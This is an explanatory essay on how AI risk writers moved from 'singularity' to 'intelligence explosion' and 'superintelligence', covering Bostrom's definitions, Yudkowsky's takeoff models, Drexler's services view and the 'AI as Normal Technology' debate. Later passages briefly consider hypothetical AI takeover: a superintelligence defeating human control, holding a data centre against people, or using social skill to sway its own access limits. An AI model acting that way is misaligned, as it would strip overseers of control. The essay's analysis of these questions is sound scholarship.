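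Naam accepted that people could in principle build smarter-than-human machines, though he expected it to be much harder than enthusiasts thought. He objected to describing this with a term for dividing by zero. He said a machine twice as smart as a human can't suddenly make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to something "pretty damned high in fairly short order". Naam replied that people should then stop saying "Singularity". By the end Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire the term, because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He proposed replacing it with "Machine Intelligence Explosion" and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies", the second of which never caught on.

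Bostrom also dropped the word that year, at the start of *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Since most of these were irrelevant to his argument, he chose "more precise terminology". He kept one related idea, the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and particularly of machine superintelligence.

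Put together, these writers' reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. "Singularity" is ambiguous.
2. People connect it with claims that AI risk researchers don't make.
3. It sounds quasi-religious.
4. It is wrong as mathematics.
5. Other terms do better on these points.

The conclusion is that researchers should use the other terms. The premises differ a good deal in how well they hold up.

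The ambiguity led to a mistake in the Institute's own writing. When Muehlhauser posted his *Singularity FAQ* for comment, it defined the singularity as the intelligence explosion, but its answer about when the singularity would happen listed predictions about other things. A reader pointed out that what Kurzweil expected in 2045 was very different from what Yudkowsky expected by 2060, and Muehlhauser corrected the answer. The *FAI FAQ draft*, written for another of the Institute's documents, answered "What is the Singularity?" by saying that people might have many things in mind and that it would explain three of them.

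*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), however, concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. That would mean the word, like most words, has a core meaning that is clearer than its looser uses. But the finding covers only careful accounts, and careless ones were the problem. *Singularity Defined and Refined* reports repeated encounters with people who thought the singularity had already happened, and blames Singularity University for reducing it to "dramatic technological change". Ambiguity also fits Muehlhauser's story badly, because the AI researcher who sent back the critique was sure that "Singularity" meant Kurzweil's theory.

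That second premise is the best supported of the four complaints. Neither the Institute nor Bostrom relied on Kurzweil's curves. Bostrom did open his first chapter with figures from the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. But Bostrom then said that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", so refuting every one of Kurzweil's trends would not have weakened it.

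Still, outsiders had some reason to make the connection. Kurzweil had helped to found the Summit, and the Institute listed him as a board member until 2010. A commenter who had read the minutes told Fox that, because of a miscommunication, Kurzweil hadn't known he was on the board for most of that time. Some people who gave up the word did not reject what Kurzweil hoped for. In a later LessWrong discussion, somebody asked whether the objection to Kurzweil was that he expected a rapid move from scarcity to a utopia of plenty. A participant replied that this part was "100% fine" but objected to his arguments, including his habit of giving exact dates for inventions without any model of what would cause them.

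The charge of religiosity is harder to assess because it concerns tone. In the most specific version, Naam complained that people treated the singularity as the answer to everything, including their health, climate change and poverty. This is a fair complaint about a habit of thought, since a word for an unspecified total change can be offered as the solution to any problem, but it doesn't bear on whether a machine could design a better machine. Changing the word doesn't prevent grand language either. On the website for his retitled book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser called the intelligence explosion "the most important event in our history" and wrote that navigating it wisely was the most important thing people could ever do. But "intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism, which made it easier to ask how the promised benefits would come about.

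The mathematical objection is the weakest, though it is popular among mathematicians. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, one writer trained in mathematics says he never liked the term "singularity" because it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time. He points out that a simple exponential could describe the explosion even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235.

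Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity in a finite time. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes 20 years, then infinitely many doublings fit into 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 years. The quantity is then proportional to 1/(40 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start, and it has a singularity at *t* = 40. Growth of this kind occurs when the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity's size.

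In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this of machine intelligence. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the second point in a comment. He wrote that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%, and that over long periods the growth of almost every measure of human output had sped up in the same way. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, because resources and the possibilities of technology run out. He thought the useful question was whether there was still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity anyway.

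Felten is therefore right that no real quantity will become infinite, but wrong to suggest that only ordinary exponential growth has precedents. Vinge used the word to describe the limits of prediction, so neither point weakens his usage much.

### What "intelligence explosion" kept

Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Bostrom went back to Good's term, "intelligence explosion". It keeps three of the seven claims bundled under "singularity": greater-than-human intelligence, self-improvement and great speed. It does not include a merger of humans and machines, abundance or a date.

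*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) was the first long treatment under the new terminology. Yudkowsky began by warning readers not to confuse the intelligence explosion with a general economic or technological speedup, "now often termed a 'Singularity'". His example was another of Hanson's models, in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software, so that computers can do skilled human work. Hanson calculated that the economy might then double every few months. The model includes this acceleration but not the other two claims, since it contains no mind smarter than the smartest living person and no mind that invents a better one.

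Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its improvements to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, as he had in 2007, but now used figures from the first human-made one, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. Because this was above one, the reaction grew, but it doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down safely after 28 minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the gradual decay of fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones, too few to keep the reaction going. If the neutrons released immediately had produced a rate of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

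An AI that can improve itself only after somebody builds new chip factories is like the Chicago reactor, whose growth depended on the late neutrons. An AI that can rewrite its own software, or buy time on existing computers, can reinvest its gains at once. Yudkowsky used this to separate three outcomes:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, returns on reinvestment are too low to sustain growth. Each equal step forward takes many times more thinking than the last, and improvement peters out.
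- In an *intelligence combustion*, returns are slightly above break-even. AI gradually takes over the thinking that the economy needs, and growth speeds up smoothly.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, returns are far above break-even and come quickly, so that one system may leave everybody else behind.

He gave the arguments for each without claiming to settle the matter. The argument for a fizzle is the one Naam used against Dvorsky a year later. Naam said that for many hard problems in computing, exponentially more computing power produces only roughly linear progress. In his reply, Dvorsky replaced "singularity" with "Machine Intelligence Explosion", which avoided the argument about infinity but was equally open to Naam's objection about diminishing returns.

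Yudkowsky's definition is also narrower than many people would guess. Most people would surely call it an explosion if the world economy started doubling every month to every year, but he classes forecasts of such growth as combustion.

Unlike "singularity", the term was meant to carry no promise of abundance and no date. Yudkowsky wrote that whether a sudden explosion would be good or bad depends on the AI's goals, and he listed its timing among the things people would like to know but probably can't. Kurzweil, by contrast, had predicted the singularity for 2045. The change was an advantage for an institute trying to persuade computer scientists, because critics now had to answer an argument about returns and couldn't simply find fault with a graph.

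### No word for the event

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, asked on Twitter whether "singularity" was still a useful term. He had been seeing it less among people who discuss the future of humanity, though many of them still thought an intelligence explosion likely. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied with a set of more exact terms. Ladish appreciated the distinctions but said he wanted a term for the outcome, and "intelligence explosion" sounds like a process.

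Nate Soares, who became the head of MIRI after Muehlhauser, answered that he still used "singularity", although the organisation had sold the name, because no other word conveyed what he meant. He used it for something like an event, following Vinge's idea that the dawn of superintelligence obscures our view of what comes next, and he called the time afterwards "post-singularity".

The gap matters because an event either has happened or hasn't, while a process can be a tenth complete or can stall. Anybody who wants to say "by then it will be too late to change course" needs a name for that point, and "intelligence explosion" refers to a process. In practice, writers stretch the term. Muehlhauser called the intelligence explosion an "event" on his book's website and identified it with the moment when machines surpass human intelligence, which in Good's account only starts the process.

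Bensinger's answer shows how the newer vocabulary separated claims that "singularity" had combined. *Rapid capability gain* means that AI goes from having little impact to having an enormous one in a short time. A *hard takeoff* is a rapid capability gain that comes as a sudden jump. In his usage, an *intelligence explosion* is a hard takeoff caused by self-improvement. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the field, makes similar distinctions and notes that a hard takeoff doesn't require self-improvement, because human researchers might produce a big enough leap on their own. Yudkowsky himself came to think that this might happen first.

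| Term | Must AI improve AI? | Must it be fast? | Must it be sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid capability gain | No | Yes | No |
| Hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | For Bensinger, but not for everyone |
| Recursive self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

"Intelligence explosion", the replacement listed for suddenness, quickly became ambiguous too. AISafety.info reports that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" while predicting a slow takeoff, in which progress is continuous but ends up extremely fast. By Bensinger's definition, that combination is a contradiction. Both men can describe clearly what they expect, but they would interpret a survey question about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion differently.

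### "Intelligence explosion" and self-improvement since 2024

"Intelligence explosion" then went out of fashion for a while too. By 2024, according to the introductory article *What is an intelligence explosion?*, people used it much less often and talked instead about "recursive self-improvement" and "takeoff speed". "Takeoff speed" leaves open how fast the change would be, whereas "explosion" implies that it would be fast.

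The research organisation Forethought brought the term "intelligence explosion" back in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the explosion mainly as a cause of other problems. It speeds up change so much that people face a series of "grand challenges" far faster than their institutions can manage, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Forethought argues that superintelligence could solve some of these challenges, but that others will arrive before it does, and that some solutions work only if people start on them early.

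This use keeps the idea of very rapid change but emphasizes its consequences for government. It is also closer to the old meaning of "singularity" than Yudkowsky's use was, because the general acceleration that he carefully separated from the intelligence explosion is now the main reason to care about the explosion. The idea of a limit to prediction has mostly disappeared. Vinge said that nobody could see past the barrier, while Forethought lists what lies beyond it and asks people to prepare. Forethought calls the time after the change "post-AGI", which serves the same purpose as Soares's "post-singularity" but ties the boundary to a kind of machine that people define in several ways.

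Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also loosens the idea of self-improvement. It uses the term *recursive self-improvement* to cover Good's chain of ever-better machines, and deliberately defines it broadly enough to apply both while humans do almost all of the work and as AI takes over more of it. Self-improvement is then a matter of degree, which researchers can try to measure, and it could be well under way before anybody noticed an explosion.

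The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (July 2026) acknowledges that AI models help to improve parts of their own systems, for example by generating training data, tuning prompts and writing code for the software around them. But it argues that self-improvement in the relevant sense hasn't begun, because a model never edits its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as it runs, and humans started every process that produces these improvements. Under Forethought's definition, self-improvement is already in its early stages.

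Forethought's position is closer to Good's. His ultraintelligent machine designs better machines, but his argument doesn't require it to alter itself while running, just as an engineer can design a faster computer without altering her own brain. The Sydney article has a stronger case about who starts the process, since Good's machine needed no human to organise each round. But this is a difference in how much people still do, and it can shrink without a model ever rewriting its own weights.

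### How much the word declined

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of how often AI risk researchers used "singularity", so the claim that they stopped rests on testimony. Besides Ladish's impression, AISafety.info says that people have used the term inconsistently and that it is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ladish and the site's writers know the field well, and the renamed institute, book and FAQ fit their accounts. But this evidence doesn't show how steep the decline was, or whether it began with Kurzweil's book in 2005, the sale in 2012 or Bostrom's book in 2014.

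In August 2025, the blog post *Superintelligence, WTF* looked up "superintelligence" in Google's Ngram viewer, which charts how often words appear in printed books. It found a few scattered early uses, then "the first real action" in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out. This fits the idea that "superintelligence" replaced "singularity", but the post didn't look up "singularity". That search would be less informative anyway, because physicists and mathematicians constantly use the word for black holes and badly behaved functions.

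The other study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), is much larger. It collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and selected over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked which hopes and fears it expressed, including a good singularity, such as one that brings immortality, and a bad one, in which machines replace or kill humans. The resulting counts track topics rather than uses of the word "singularity", so a worker could mark a paragraph about human extinction as a bad singularity even if the journalist never used the word. The sample also left out any paragraph about the singularity that contained none of the three search terms.

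Fast and Horvitz found that the share of articles about AI expressing fear of losing control of it rose to more than triple its 1980s level. The worry that the Singularity Institute had tried to spread was therefore becoming more common in the press during the years when the Institute gave up its name. The figures can't show whether the new vocabulary contributed, because the rise may have had other causes, such as the rapid progress of machine learning after 2009.

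The word never disappeared from the field. LessWrong editors were still updating its "Singularity" entry in 2021. *Tech company singularities and steering them to reduce x-risk*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, coined the term "tech company singularity" for use in planning how to reduce the risk of human extinction. Outside the field, company heads made the word fashionable again, and their critics had to use it to reply. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, a response to Altman and Musk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that there would ever be "a single magic moment" to call the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines advance along them at different rates.

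## Superintelligence as a level of ability

When Bostrom gave up "singularity" for more precise terms, he already had "superintelligence", which he had defined in the 1990s. The term refers only to a system's level of ability, but critics argue that people who use it also make assumptions about minds, goals and power that aren't in the definition.

### Bostrom's definitions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted wisdom and social skills among them as well as creativity in science. In his 2014 book, a superintelligence is an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people, and it has to be this far ahead in "virtually all domains of interest". A later chapter gives a third definition, in which the machine must outperform "the best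 current human minds", but only across "many very general cognitive domains". In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) points out that Bostrom concedes this wording is vague.

"Greatly exceeds" rules out a machine that is only slightly better than people, but Bostrom gives no figure. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, is a little more exact and defines a scale for each kind of task. A *weakly superhuman* machine beats most people every time and the very best people most of the time. A *strongly superhuman* one beats everybody by a significant margin. *Optimal* performance, the top of the scale, can't be improved on. Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman or optimal at every cognitive task. He includes optimal performance because in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can't beat a careful human.

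People also disagree about which humans a superintelligence must outperform. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he didn't think there was one standard definition. His own is roughly an AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". Outperforming all humans combined is a far more demanding standard, because the machine would have to do better than the whole physics profession, not just the best physicist.

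In Bostrom's definition, "virtually all" allows exceptions, and "of interest" suggests which exceptions don't matter. He says in a note that he would still call a very fast system superintelligent if it could do everything people can except dance a mazurka. He cares about abilities with "economic or strategic significance".

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence included wisdom in 1998 but not in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The book describes wisdom as getting the important things approximately right. In it, Bostrom imagines a vast, well-coordinated organisation that can invent almost anything but neglects the risk of destroying itself. If it were capable enough, it would count as a superintelligence despite its lack of wisdom.

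Bostrom deliberately doesn't specify how a superintelligence would be designed. It could be one computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue", and *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) adds a human brain with extra circuitry. He also leaves open whether it is conscious, so a machine that feels nothing could still qualify. This point is missing from the 1997 draft of his paper (Bostrom, 1997). Bostrom accepts that consciousness might matter greatly for moral questions, but his book is about the causes and effects of superintelligence. Wilks thinks Bostrom says too little about design. He complains that Bostrom declares AI dangerous without studying its methods in detail, whereas Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned people about his chatbot ELIZA, "at least … built it first".

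### Speed, collective and quality

Very different systems could meet the 2014 definition, so Bostrom divides them into three forms.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because four hours would equal about four and a half years of human thinking. At a million times human speed, eight hours would equal about 900 years. Bostrom counts this as superintelligence, although Vinge had called it only "weakly superhuman".

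A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our means of communication and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He expects new ideas would arrive there very quickly.

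This assumes that more minds produce more ideas. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, one reader objected that we have perhaps a thousand times as many composers as the 18th century had, but not a thousand Mozarts. The reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and argued that this was because scientists can't absorb most of what their colleagues publish. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on the material were simple, and each later one was much harder. If either explanation is right, MegaEarth's geniuses might go unread or quickly run out of easy problems. The planet would then not qualify as a collective superintelligence, since Bostrom defines the term by performance.

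A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". No example exists, so Bostrom compares humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than we do, but they lack complex language and can't plan far ahead. A quality superintelligence would exceed our intelligence by at least as much as we exceed that of elephants or chimpanzees. It might solve problems that no number of ordinary people could solve together, just as many mediocre writers working together might never produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

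*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms on the small task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. It isn't clear what "ten times the quality" would mean. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually build the other two, but that there may be no definite ranking of what they can do directly.

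### A Go program and a large company

A Go program that beats every human is strongly superhuman on Yudkowsky's scale, but only at Go. It can't translate a letter or plan a budget, so it isn't a superintelligence. Bostrom says the same of the chess program Deep Fritz. He allows phrases such as "engineering superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people in one field, if the speaker states the restriction. Wilks notes that the definition has to require superiority in many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

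Deciding when a system has mastered enough domains is harder. Suppose engineers extend the Go program to chess, then to translation, then to proving theorems. At some point it will be superhuman in "virtually all domains", but Bostrom doesn't list the domains or say how to count them, so chess and Go might be two domains or one. This makes the definition hard to apply to the AI of late 2026, whose abilities are very uneven.

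A large company can do many things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner, but in 1998 Bostrom gave two reasons why companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They "are not intellects", and they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

By 2014 Bostrom had given up the first reason. He now treated firms, countries and even humankind as collective intelligences, at least "if we adopt a somewhat abstract perspective". MegaEarth isn't a single mind either, yet he counts it as a superintelligence. An ordinary company still doesn't qualify, but only because it doesn't vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including all other organisations. He says that even adding 50% to the world's population wouldn't meet that standard.

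Companies are also slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react immediately, but the company-level thinking happened months or years earlier, when managers set up procedures and incentives.

The company example shows that the definitions are inconsistent, because a system only has to beat individual human minds to meet the general definition but must also beat organisations to meet the collective one. An AI could outdo every person at every task and still achieve less than a large firm or a scientific field.

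### What the term keeps from "singularity"

The definition includes only the first of the seven claims that people grouped under "singularity". Bostrom argued for his views on the other six separately.

| Claim | Does the definition require it? | Bostrom's separate view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greater-than-human intelligence | Yes | Achievable by several routes |
| 2. Self-improvement | No | Could cause an intelligence explosion |
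| 3. Great speed | No | More likely than surveyed experts thought to follow soon after human-level AI |
| 4. Unpredictability | No | Hard, perhaps impossible, to picture its abilities |
| 5. Human–machine merger | No, but it allows one | Machines would outclass even enhanced humans |
| 6. Abundance | No | Extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fairly likely |
| 7. A date | No | By about 2033, in the 1998 paper; much less definite in 2014 |

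"Speed superintelligence" refers to fast thinking, not fast change in the world, so the name can mislead. A superintelligence would still be one if engineers needed 200 years of gradual work to build it. The people of 2045 in Kurzweil's forecast, with their minds extended by machines, would also count as superintelligent, so people can use the term to describe his singularity without accepting that it will happen.

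### Is intelligence one quantity?

One common objection is that the word "superintelligence" treats intelligence as a single quantity, like height, and assumes that engineers could increase it without limit. Critics argue that intelligence is a collection of different skills with no common scale. Without such a scale, a machine can't be far more intelligent than people, so the word has no clear meaning.

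The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. Aaronson answered with a qualified yes but admitted that he couldn't give necessary and sufficient conditions for it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's neglect of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his book's argument.

However, the definition doesn't need a single scale, because it compares the machine with the best humans in each domain separately. The machine is superintelligent if it is far ahead in nearly every domain. Similarly, if one decathlete easily wins every event, nobody has to decide how many centimetres in the high jump are worth a second in the 1,500 metres. The judges need such a rule only when different athletes win different events. A common scale is needed for mixed cases, which include all AI so far, and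 for claims that a machine is "twice as smart" as a person.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that standard definitions confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, but an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing more. Since Bostrom's definition is about performance, a machine could meet it without being able to change itself. Such a machine might still design a better successor, as in Good's argument.

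In his 1998 paper, Bostrom accepts that physics limits how much information a given volume and amount of energy can hold, and that computing power can't grow exponentially for ever. He never claimed that superintelligence would be "without limit". His argument needs only enough room above the human level, and in his book he gives some reasons to expect it. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, compared with 300 million for light. These figures compare components, so they don't show that a mind made of faster parts would be proportionally better.

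Some tasks may also be too unpredictable for any mind to do well. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts "very real limits to prediction" but concludes that in practice they don't set much of an upper bound on what AI could do.

### One mind or many services

Drexler's main objection is to the assumption that a superintelligence would be a single agent with goals. People reach it in three steps:

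1. A superintelligence is an intellect.
2. An intellect is a mind that makes decisions in order to achieve its goals.
3. A superintelligence is therefore an agent that pursues its own goals in the world.

Drexler rejects the second step. He thinks it seems natural only because the only high-level intelligence we know is that of human minds, which evolved to guide organisms through life. Bostrom had warned readers not to expect AI to resemble people, since human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler answers that minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems.

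Drexler calls his alternative *comprehensive AI services*. Developers automate one task after another, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips and improving training algorithms. Each success speeds up the next, so AI could improve very fast without any system rewriting itself. Eventually the services cover nearly every task, including building new services on request. Some systems propose designs, while others criticise or test them. At the EA Global conference in 2018, Drexler said that in this picture agents "are not central, they are products".

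Translation is his example of a service that could be superintelligent and safe. A translation system takes in one text and produces another, and then its job is finished. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its translations, but the task would not require it to make plans for the world or acquire resources.

A theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern seems to support the opposite view, that any highly intelligent system must be trying to maximise something in the world. According to the theorem, an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it assigned each outcome *o* a utility *u*(*o*) and chose the action with the highest expected utility, Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action.

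Drexler shows that the theorem is too weak for this. If *u* has the same value for every outcome, all actions have the same expected utility, so a system that is indifferent to what happens still maximises expected utility. So does a system that does nothing, or one that acts only once. A group of rational agents also needn't maximise any single utility function. Treating the group as one agent leaves out a client's option to ask one member to find the faults in another's plan.

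Bostrom's definition allows for Drexler's services. In 1998 he wrote that a network of computers could qualify, and in 2014 that a collective superintelligence could be "loosely integrated". Drexler says that comprehensive AI abilities must not be equated with superintelligence "as usually envisioned", so he objects mainly to how people picture superintelligence. He concedes that somebody could combine services into a single agent, that people will want AI that plans and acts, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical about many of his conclusions.

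Drexler expected translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from largely separate systems. AI companies have instead built general models that do many jobs, and sell them as agents because customers want to hand over long tasks. This counts against his forecast but not against his point about the definition, because a general model can translate a page superbly without having any goal beyond that page.

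### Does ability bring power?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the common argument that a machine much more intelligent than humans would dominate them, just as humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. They think that human power comes from tools and not from raw intelligence, and that AI is another tool. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts and divide them into capability, which is what a system can do, and power. For example, a brilliant general in a prison cell is very capable but has little power.

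Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people and organisations can remain in control of very capable AI, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. Their methods of control include audits, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan also stresses the "big gap between models and products"; a model's test scores don't show whether anybody can do useful work with it.

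The definition of superintelligence doesn't include power, but it does include most of the skills that people use to gain power. Bostrom listed social skills in 1998, and his "domains of interest" in 2014 are those that matter economically or strategically. A superintelligence would also be better than people at inventing and using tools. Whether it gained power would depend on what its owners let it access, how much time it had and whether other AI systems were guarding against it. Giving a system only the access its task needs, known as least privilege, is a sensible precaution, but somebody has to decide what access that is, and a system with superhuman social skills might influence the decision.

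*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, raises another weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor say their account of how people and AI will divide the work doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. Their reassurance about control therefore depends partly on that idea being incoherent. If the domain-by-domain definition makes sense, they still need an argument about controlling a machine that meets it.

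Some newer definitions come closer to including power. MIRI describes artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A country's military capacity normally includes its weapons and troops as well as the skill of its generals, so MIRI's wording, read literally, would mean that a superintelligence is already powerful.

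### Does the word assume what needs showing?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly include goals in their definition of superintelligence. They divide intelligence into prediction, which means anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which means choosing actions that lead to the outcomes one wants. SuperSummary's study guide of the same name quotes their definition of superintelligence as "a mind much more capable than any human" at almost all problems of prediction and steering. This definition uses "mind" where Bostrom's uses "intellect", and it involves goals because steering requires a preferred outcome.

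This definition answers part of the complaint about vagueness, because prediction can be scored numerically. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, explains that developers train AI by rewarding it according to the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the truth. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who gave rain a 50% chance scores −1 if it rains, one who said 90% scores about −0.15, and one who said 1% scores about −6.6. The best possible score is zero, so predictive ability has a ceiling for any given set of questions.

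Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand that smuggles their conclusion into the definition of intelligence". The criticism has some merit. If keeping control of a data centre against human opposition is a steering problem, a superintelligence is by definition much better at it than any human, so the definition already settles whether it could win. An AI that tried to take over and failed because it was bad at steering would not count as superintelligent.

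But the definition establishes less than the review suggests. It compares the machine with any single human, and a machine that can outwit any one person might still lose to governments and companies acting together. The definition also doesn't show that anybody will build such a machine, or that it would want something harmful. A more sympathetic review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

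The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that people will build superintelligence at all. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes an interview in which Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would be disastrous but not how people would come to build them. Newport compares this to a bioethicist giving an hour-long talk on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, when the audience would first want to know why anybody expects to clone one. He thinks that people worried about AI risk spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence existed, and that after ChatGPT appeared they began to ask what would happen *when* it did, without giving reasons to expect that it would.

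This is a fair complaint about careless uses of the word, but not about the definition, which would be just as clear if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Bostrom also gave reasons, which people can dispute, for expecting one to be built. In 1998 he estimated that a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses carrying some 100 signals a second, performs at most around 10¹⁷ operations a second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach that figure between 2015 and 2024, then considered how programmers might obtain the software by copying the brain's methods of learning.

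Newport says that when he presses believers for such an argument, nearly all of them fall back on Good's idea that a slightly smarter AI would build a smarter one, and so on. He replied in late 2025 that nobody knew how to make an AI that could build cutting-edge computer systems by itself, and that the best coding models struggled with anything beyond basic demonstrations. The second claim is out of date, because the leading models now often finish day-long software tasks. But they still don't build their successors without people, so it is reasonable for Newport to ask for an argument about the remaining steps.

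A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models answered him in the comments. The researcher argued that human brains run on some kind of algorithm, and that running it on fast chips would produce superintelligence even without self-improvement. If thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and some founders of the field warned that it could kill everybody, it would be sensible to talk about fences. Another reader pointed out that mind reading should also be possible if brains are purely physical, yet nobody seems close to it. That is a good reason not to assume that something will happen by a certain date just because it is possible, but people don't need a date to start planning for something that might well happen within twenty years.

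## Superintelligence in company names, campaigns and US government documents

After 2023 the word "superintelligence" spread well beyond the researchers who had chosen it for its precision. Companies used it in their names and plans, and campaigners asked governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. In September 2026 the US executive branch made "Super Intelligence" the official name for all AI.

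### Safe, personal and humanist

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They didn't define "superintelligence", but they used it much as Bostrom does, for a level of ability that nobody has yet reached. The word "safe" in the company's name implies that safety is a separate property that engineers have to add.

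In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted everybody to have one that "helps you achieve your goals". He thought other companies wanted to use it centrally to automate all valuable work. The word "personal" specifies whom the machine works for, which Bostrom's definition leaves open, but it also makes the machine sound less powerful. Zuckerberg's examples included making things, having adventures and being a better friend. A good assistant could help with all of these and still be worse at science than a graduate student, so a company might sell "personal superintelligence" without building what Bostrom described.

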